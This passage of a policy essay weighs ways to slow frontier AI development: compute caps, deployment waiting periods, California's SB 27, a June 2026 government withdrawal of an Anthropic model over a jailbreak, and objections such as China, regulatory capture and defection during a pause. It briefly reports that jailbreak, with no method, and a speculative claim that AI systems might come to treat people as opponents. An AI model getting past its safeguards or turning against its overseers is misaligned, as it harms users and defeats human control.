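2. It decides whether each job helps to make AI more capable. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts towards capabilities.
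3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describes a random sample of the projects that it didn't count as capabilities research.
4. An independent auditor checks the figures.

A company or government could limit the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research. In a version of this proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power for this research and 19% to serve customers. They roughly estimate that capping the research at 15% from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period when AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They don't think a year would be enough to make AI safe, and would use it to put a more lasting policy in place. They published the proposal quickly and aren't very confident in its details.

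Simple arithmetic suggests the estimate is plausible. Lowering research's share of computing power from 64% to 15% cuts the amount available for research to less than a quarter. If a company's total computing power doubles every six months, the capped company has about as much for research as it would have had a year earlier without the cap.

Gan assumes that halving the computing power for research reduces its speed by only about 29%, because researchers can drop their least useful experiments first. On that assumption, research under the cap would run at about 48% of its previous speed, rather than a quarter of it.

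Companies would have strong reasons to misreport. A company could describe capabilities research as safety work, or do it on rented computers without telling the auditor. Dean and Larsen accept that the basic method isn't good enough to verify a slowdown, but think more thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company under a 15% cap could be using 21%.

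A waiting period needs similar checks. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies could evade nearly any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work where no one monitors it. Disclosure would therefore be useful even to someone who hasn't decided whether to slow AI down, and it restricts nothing by itself.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, two members of the group, elifland and romeo (2026), say they think caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, but would ideally use both. A cap slows research at once, while a waiting period has more effect later, when each new model would otherwise speed up research a great deal.

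### California's SB 27

On 8 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced a California bill with both mechanisms, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, or SB 27. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, both would start on 1 April 2027:

- Research cap: a developer could use no more than a set percentage of its computing power for frontier AI research and development.
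- Waiting period: for a set time after anyone last changed a frontier model's weights, the developer could train, test and sell the model or use it for safety and security, but couldn't use it to automate frontier research.

The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait, so nobody can say how much time it would buy. Lifland and colleagues think it might "quite optimistically" buy about a year. They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project.

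SB 27 would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the previous 12 months, a threshold much like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested for regulating companies instead of models. But both of the bill's mechanisms also have a threshold for models, covering only those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's figure.

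Lifland and colleagues worry most about this exemption, because a new model just below the threshold might be better at research than the older, larger models that the waiting period would allow. Companies could then avoid much of the rule's effect by using small models.

Developers could also pass research to startups, which could use the new models without waiting. Independent checks of how companies use their computing power would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, the state would largely have to trust the companies' own figures, which seems a serious weakness because the law's main effect depends on them. From July 2027, though, California's Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of progress in other ways, or make companies use a minimum share of their computing power for safety.

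The bill might also come too late. One member of the AI Futures Project has a median estimate of May 2027 for AI that can fully automate AI research, and the rest have medians later that year. If they are right, a law that took effect in April would have little time to work before the acceleration it is meant to slow.

### Will anyone slow down for a year?

A cap that would delay AI by a year is useful only if somebody adopts it. A panel of Swift Centre forecasters, commissioned by Macroscopic Ventures, gave a combined estimate of 19% that deliberate pacing, voluntary or compulsory, will delay AI that outperforms experts by a year or more (Oscar, *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*).

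Shorter delays look much more likely. Some forecasters thought that existing voluntary measures might already have caused a month's delay. The panel disagreed about compulsory measures. Four forecasters put the chance that the American government will cause a month's delay at 25 to 30%, and four put it at 55 to 70%. Those who gave the lower estimates tended to expect powerful AI sooner, which would leave less time to pass a law. The panel thought state governments were more likely than the federal government to try to slow AI down, but less able to cause a long delay.

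The forecasters disagreed even more about whether a one-year delay, if it happened, would last two years, with estimates from 17% to 80%. Much of this disagreement came from different views of how quickly China would catch up and whether it would agree to slow down too.

Oscar added the panel's forecast to the AI Futures Project's dates and found that deliberate pacing moved the median arrival of expert-beating AI back by 7 to 9 months. The calculation assumes that pacing is equally likely whether powerful AI is near or far away. Oscar doubts this and thinks governments with longer to prepare are more likely to act. Oscar also suggests that the forecasters may have underestimated how a short pause could lead to a longer one by giving people time to become concerned and organise.

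### How far the estimates depend on one model

Most of these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or from people who use its model. Gould and Bostock ran the model, and Gan based the main scenario on the group's judgements. The estimate of 126 days for superintelligence looks consistent with Lifland's 3.5 to 5 months for AI that beats experts, but their agreement is weak evidence for either because both come from the same model. The Swift forecasters made their own judgements about whether anyone would cause a long delay, but those don't test the estimates for particular measures.

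Changing one assumption can shift the forecast more than any of the slowing measures. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the group's model to separate two parts of what researchers call "taste". The first is choosing experiments whose results will hold up at a larger scale. The second is judging whether a better test score means that a model is more useful, which is hard to check and therefore hard to train an AI to do. If AI improves at both as quickly as the AI Futures Project assumes, the forecast date for expert-beating AI is June 2027. If it improves much more slowly at the second, the date moves to February 2029. That 20-month difference is longer than the estimated delay from a 90-day wait or a 15% cap.

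Researchers also disagree about why AI has been advancing faster. METR estimated that AI itself was responsible for 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research over the past year. In Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the share falls below 50%, because a company whose researchers work faster will also buy more computing power to test their ideas. One model that Tadepalli uses makes progress in software proportional to

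labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power<sup>0.45</sup>

where labour includes work by AI. Doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, while doubling computing power alone raises it by about 37%. If Tadepalli is right, a cap would buy more time than METR's figure suggests, and a waiting period would buy less.

Anthropic's 14-day wait could help settle this. METR's staff inside the company could compare how quickly researchers work with the previous model during the wait and with the new one afterwards. If the new model made research 25% faster, the wait would delay its successor by about three days. If it doubled the speed, the delay would be seven days. METR would need to watch several models before it could trust the result, since the speed of research also depends on which projects are under way.

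The group's dates will provide a slower test. If AI still can't fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and nobody has deliberately slowed it down much, the model's forecast was probably too fast. That wouldn't by itself show how much time a cap or a wait could gain. To estimate that, researchers could use the disclosures Dean and Larsen propose and compare companies that devote different shares of their computing power to research. If companies that devote much smaller shares progress almost as quickly, a cap will gain less time than its supporters expect.

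## What interference could damage

In June 2026 the American government forced an advanced AI model off the market for almost three weeks, which shows some of the damage a restriction can do. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. On 12 June Anthropic disabled both versions for every customer.

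### The order of 12 June 2026

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m., allowed the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, and gave no details of the threat.

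At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a power to control exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But the order applied to citizens of every foreign country, including allies.

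It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a Fable user never sees the model's weights or source code, only its answers. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) is less dismissive, calling the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

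### How good the evidence was

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow "jailbreak", a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company said it had received only verbal evidence. It suspected that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would in effect stop every company from releasing new models.

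Anthropic later reported its own tests in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws that Fable had found for Amazon's researchers. Fable had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too.

The government disagreed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness".

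Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and concluded that the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders need every day. Anthropic had given her the report, so she wasn't a randomly chosen reviewer, but dozens of other security specialists signed an open letter against the order, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They asked the government to consult industry and academia, make AI rules democratically, give companies time to fix problems and restrict no more than safety requires, as Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026) reported.

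In July a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, where the expert judgement had come from. Kessler said the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and that other departments had not reviewed it and weren't legally required to. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, S&P Global (2026) reported. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, the order looks like an overreaction, though officials may have known something they didn't disclose.

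On 26 June the government allowed selected American organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Users therefore lost Fable for 19 days and got back a slightly less useful version, because of a technique that revealed only what weaker models could also find.

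### What a proper law would have changed

Any power to withdraw a released model would have caused some of this damage. Officials will sometimes act on a false alarm. A model that finds flaws for attackers also finds them for defenders, so withdrawing it takes it from both. Withdrawal also disrupts businesses that have built the model into their products. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to trace every internal tool that might send requests to the two models, and companies would have to do the same after any sudden withdrawal.

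Other damage came from using the wrong law. Export controls regulate who receives a technology, so the department targeted foreigners, even though a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. Rozenshtein warned that such controls might keep out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. A law about AI releases could instead specify how dangerous a flaw must be, require written evidence and set a deadline for repairs. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some restrictions may be justified, asked Congress for a transparent process of this kind.

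Anthropic has begun drafting a possible standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

1. How far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
2. How many kinds of attack it makes possible.
3. How little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it.
4. How easily somebody could discover it.

Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first measure. But a fair process could be too slow for a real emergency. If a jailbreak let anyone shut down a power grid, nobody would want to give the developer two weeks to respond. A law could let officials suspend a model at once, with the order lapsing after a few days unless they showed their evidence to an independent body. The June order was fast enough, and it showed that a government can stop the public use of a model within hours without any new AI law, though this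 power doesn't cover research inside the company by American staff.

### Helping China

Fear of losing to China had already weakened American AI policy before President Trump issued an executive order on 2 June. He had dropped a plan for 90 days of government cybersecurity testing before release after industry leaders argued that it would slow the United States relative to China. The order set up a voluntary scheme of up to 30 days and ruled out compulsory licensing, according to the think tank R Street.

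Chinese developers make the best downloadable models, which are some months behind the leading American ones. A long American slowdown could therefore use up the whole lead. But if Lifland and colleagues are right, it would also slow Chinese developers, by an amount that depends on how far China relies on American work. To use invented numbers, if the United States led by six months and delayed its own progress by a year, it would stay ahead only if China were delayed by more than six months.

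- If China loses no time, it ends up six months ahead.
- If China loses six months, the two countries end up level.
- If China loses nine months, the United States keeps a lead of three months.

A slowdown at American labs would probably slow Chinese labs less the longer it lasted. A developer that is behind can learn a lot by copying, but once it has nearly caught up, there is little left to copy, and its speed depends on its own researchers and chips. So the argument that slower American labs also slow Chinese ones is fairly good for a slowdown of a few months but much weaker for one of several years.

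Interference can also help China commercially. R Street argues that the June order showed other countries that the United States may cut off their access to American models at any time, without having to say why. Those countries now have more reason to build their own models or find another supplier. Clear rules would reduce this problem, because a customer in Canada could at least see what might lead to a suspension.

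An agreement with China would answer the objection better than any domestic rule. After a summit in September, the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, Axios reported that month. Trump met President Xi again in Shenzhen in November and said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. In its account, which Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American Treasury secretary also described an agreement on human involvement in military decisions, but Voice of America found no mention of it in the written statements. These talks make cooperation more plausible, but none of the announcements limits how fast either country develops AI. American officials would still be taking a considerable risk if they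 assumed that China would join a slowdown.

### Rules that suit the largest companies

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, voiced a similar suspicion in October, before Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) describes an interview in which Michael spoke of companies that ask the government to stop them from doing something dangerous so that their rivals don't get there first.

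Compliance can favour large companies, because much of the work costs about the same whatever the size of the business. If testing a frontier model cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.04% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion and 40% for a startup with revenue of $50 million.

Legislators can avoid most of this by exempting small developers, as California's SB 27 would. But a company approaching the spending threshold would have a reason to stop growing, and a more generous exemption would give larger companies more reason to pass restricted work to exempt ones.

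Limits on research could also protect leading companies from competition. If every large company may use at most 15% of its computing power for research, a company with ten times its rival's computing power can still do ten times as much research. A complete halt would protect whichever company was ahead when it began, at least until exempt developers caught up. Leading companies may therefore gain from a slowdown even if it costs them a lot of money, and a company about to lose its lead may gain most.

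Exemptions can't fix the conflict of interest that arises when AI companies help write the rules. Critics of the June order wanted officials to listen to technical experts, many of whom work for AI companies. The companies drafting the planned standard for jailbreaks, for example, know more about jailbreaks than almost anyone, but they also sell the models that governments would judge by it. Independent testers would reduce the conflict if the companies didn't pay them, a condition METR already insists on.

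### Power in the hands of governments

A government that can stop dangerous models can also control AI companies by threatening to stop their models. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to loosen contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American firm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated when the Commerce Department issued its order in June.

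None of this proves that the June order was a punishment. An administration official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the same level of danger. But the department hadn't published any criteria, so outsiders couldn't check whether it was treating companies equally. R Street warns that this or any future administration could use the same tool against any developer it found inconvenient.

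Officials have since been open about using it as a threat. Kessler told the House committee that companies that didn't follow the voluntary testing scheme now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". Michael, who also oversees how AI companies report incidents to the government, agreed in October that export controls were an appropriate way to keep them in line. On 26 June OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved partners first, at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reported the request. A company that has just watched a competitor lose its best product for 19 days may feel compelled to follow a scheme that is legally voluntary.

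Defenders of regulation can reply that the government took its power to block models from existing export law. Refusing to pass an AI law would leave that power in place, with no published standard and little outside scrutiny. Rozenshtein wants Congress to replace improvisation with meaningful standards and a defined process. This reply is strong if the new law would be the only way to block a model. If a president could still use export controls instead, the law would add a second threat to companies.

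The damage a bad government could do also depends on the kind of limit it enforces. Lifland and colleagues would ideally have regulators cap each company's risk, for example at a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe per month. But they admit that this would be less robust against a malicious or incompetent government, because risk assessments are subjective. An official who wanted to hurt a company could commission an inflated estimate of its risk. It would be harder to invent a breach of a limit on computing power, because auditors could count the chips.

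Even an honest government could gain a worrying advantage from seeing every model first. The testing scheme gives officials up to 30 days with a model before the public can use it, and they help choose who else gets early access. If the wait grew to a year while AI was advancing quickly, the military and police might have much more capable AI than the journalists and courts that hold them to account. But a few companies already have such an advantage over everyone else because they use their own models before releasing them, and that concentration of power is also worrying.

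### Benefits that arrive late

AI might help researchers find treatments sooner, so slowing its development could lead to more deaths. The harm depends on how much a better model would have helped. Suppose scientists would need four years to discover a drug with today's AI and six more to test it on patients. If a better model halved the discovery time, the drug would arrive after eight years instead of ten.

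Now suppose a government halts AI development for a year just before that model appears. During the halt, the scientists complete a quarter of the discovery work with existing models. They finish the rest in 18 months once they have the better model, and the drug arrives after eight and a half years, six months later than it would have without the halt. If the drug saves 100,000 lives a year, 50,000 people have died because of the halt. If only the better model could have discovered the drug, the delay would be a full year and the deaths would double.

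The number is very uncertain, since a new model might contribute little to medicine, or doctors might be slow to use the discoveries it led to. Faster clinical trials, which Kapoor and colleagues want, could save some of the lost time without making AI more capable.

A pause in AI development doesn't have to reduce the use of AI. Lifland and colleagues suggest enforcing a pause by making companies devote all their computing power to running models for customers. If a company had been using 19% of its computing power this way, as in their group's example, its customers could get about five times as much. Hospitals and laboratories might then use AI more during the first months of a pause than they would have without one. This advantage would shrink as the models grew older, but it makes a short pause less harmful than one might expect.

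A catastrophe would also destroy medical benefits, along with much else. That justifies a delay only if the delay makes a catastrophe less likely.

### When regulation lowers welfare

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a mathematical model of an AI race to show how enforcing safety can leave developers worse off overall. In the model, developers compete for a large prize. Careful developers pay for precautions, while careless ones work *s* times as fast but each have a probability *p* of a setback that destroys everything they have gained.

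If the race is short, the prize matters much more than anything developers earn along the way. When all of them are careless, they reach the prize *s* times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Carelessness therefore gives them more on average when

(1 − *p*) × *s* > 1, or *p* < 1 − 1/*s*

Competition gives developers a reason to be careless even when the risk is much higher than this. Two careful developers share the prize, but a careless developer racing a careful one can take all of it. In the model, carelessness spreads until *p* reaches 1 − 1/(3*s*). The results below assume that careless developers work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones.

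| Chance of a setback | What developers do without regulation | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | They are careless and gain from it on average | Welfare falls |
| 33% to 78% | They are careless and lose from it on average | Welfare rises |
| Above 78% | They are careful anyway | No effect |

If the chance of a setback is 20%, for example, careless developers get 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times the benefit that careful ones would, so forcing them to be careful loses a sixth of it. If the chance is 50%, they get only 0.75 times as much, so regulation raises welfare by a third.

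In a long race, by contrast, Han and colleagues find that developers care more about what they earn along the way, and most are careful without being forced. If the risk is low, society may gain by encouraging them to take more risk. A regulator therefore needs to know roughly how close the prize is as well as how dangerous carelessness would be. If Amodei is right that AI may soon automate its own development, the results for a short race are the relevant ones.

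The 33% threshold is far too high for a danger to the whole world. Welfare in the model is the competitors' average gain, and a setback can at worst wipe out that gain. If a setback also did harm to other people worth ten times the benefit of a safe race, carelessness would be better only if 1.5(1 − *p*) − 10*p* were greater than 1, which requires *p* to be below about 4%. The model is a good argument against enforcing burdensome precautions where only the developers are likely to lose, but a much weaker one for letting a developer risk everyone else's lives.

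### Defection during a pause

Some opponents of a pause think it would create worse incentives than the race it stopped. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 blog post, records an informal conversation between a supporter of a pause and an opponent known as antra, who contributes to Anima Labs, an AI group. The supporter was more wary of pausing afterward.

Antra argues that anyone who secretly developed better AI during a pause could gain an enormous advantage. A company or government could use a powerful AI model in secret every day, whereas a country usually has to reveal a nuclear weapon to benefit from it. Antra also thinks a large amount of computing power is already unrecorded. Small groups now have little reason to use it for research on more capable AI, because they expect the leading companies to develop it first. A pause would remove those competitors and make the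 research worthwhile. Antra predicts that a ban on training new models would last at most three or four years before somebody broke it.

Antra also expects politics to make a pause almost impossible to end. If developers expected this too, they would have even less reason to wait. A pause could then continue to bind law-abiding developers long after others had begun to ignore it. Antra adds that AI systems might come to see people as opponents if people treated them mainly as something to contain, though this is much more speculative than the point about secret research.

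The supporter replied that a pause could work if governments planned its incentives carefully in advance, and that new companies could flourish by building smaller models for particular purposes. A simpler reply is that somebody who has to hide a training run will probably have fewer chips and researchers than a company that can work openly. Cheating would shorten the delay, but it wouldn't necessarily make the pause useless. The objection becomes more serious as developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, because they could then hide training runs in more places. It applies less to a waiting period or a partial cap, since companies could keep making progress legally.

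### The jump when a pause ends

Companies could keep buying chips during a pause and then use them all at once when it ended. If a company's computing power doubled every six months, it would have four times as much after a one-year pause. Its first new model could be a much bigger step than usual, giving evaluators less chance to study intermediate models. People who worry about this call the unused capacity a "compute overhang".

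The danger of a pause is that the delayed progress would then happen in less time, even if AI ended up no more advanced than it would have been otherwise. The jump after the pause would be smaller if companies bought fewer chips because they had no new models to train. But keeping chips busy serving customers during the pause could make the problem worse, since those chips would earn money and companies could quickly move them back to research.

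A regulator could avoid a sudden jump by raising the limit in steps. Suppose it let the computing power used for research double every three months after the one-year pause, while the total kept doubling every six. Research computing would take another year to catch up with the chips available. Evaluators could examine the models at each step, and the regulator could delay the next increase if they found a serious problem. But progress would stay slow for longer, so more of the benefits that a short pause was supposed to preserve would be lost.

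### Which damage better rules could prevent

Better design could prevent much of this damage, though it would leave some risk in almost every case.

| Possible damage | What could reduce it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A needless recall | A published standard, written evidence and orders that expire quickly | Occasional false alarms |
| Lost ground to China | Chip controls and an agreement that both sides can verify | A rival that refuses to join or cheats |
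| Protection for large companies | Exemptions based on spending, and independent testers | Influence over technical standards |
| Political abuse | One law for all developers, with limits that auditors can measure | A government that ignores the law or uses another one |
| Late medicines | Continued access to existing models | Discoveries that only better models could make |
| Secret development | Records of chips and inspections | Small projects that inspectors miss |
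| A jump after a pause | Limits that rise in steps | A longer slowdown |

The objections about late medicines and uncooperative rivals count to some degree against any effective slowdown, however carefully legislators write it. But someone could accept most of the complaints about the June order and still want the government to be able to block a model, as Anthropic did on the evening it lost access to its own.

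The remedies can also conflict. Inspectors need wide powers to find a secret project, but a government could use those powers to spy on companies it dislikes. A law that expires every year would make a permanent ban less likely but would encourage companies to stockpile chips and wait.
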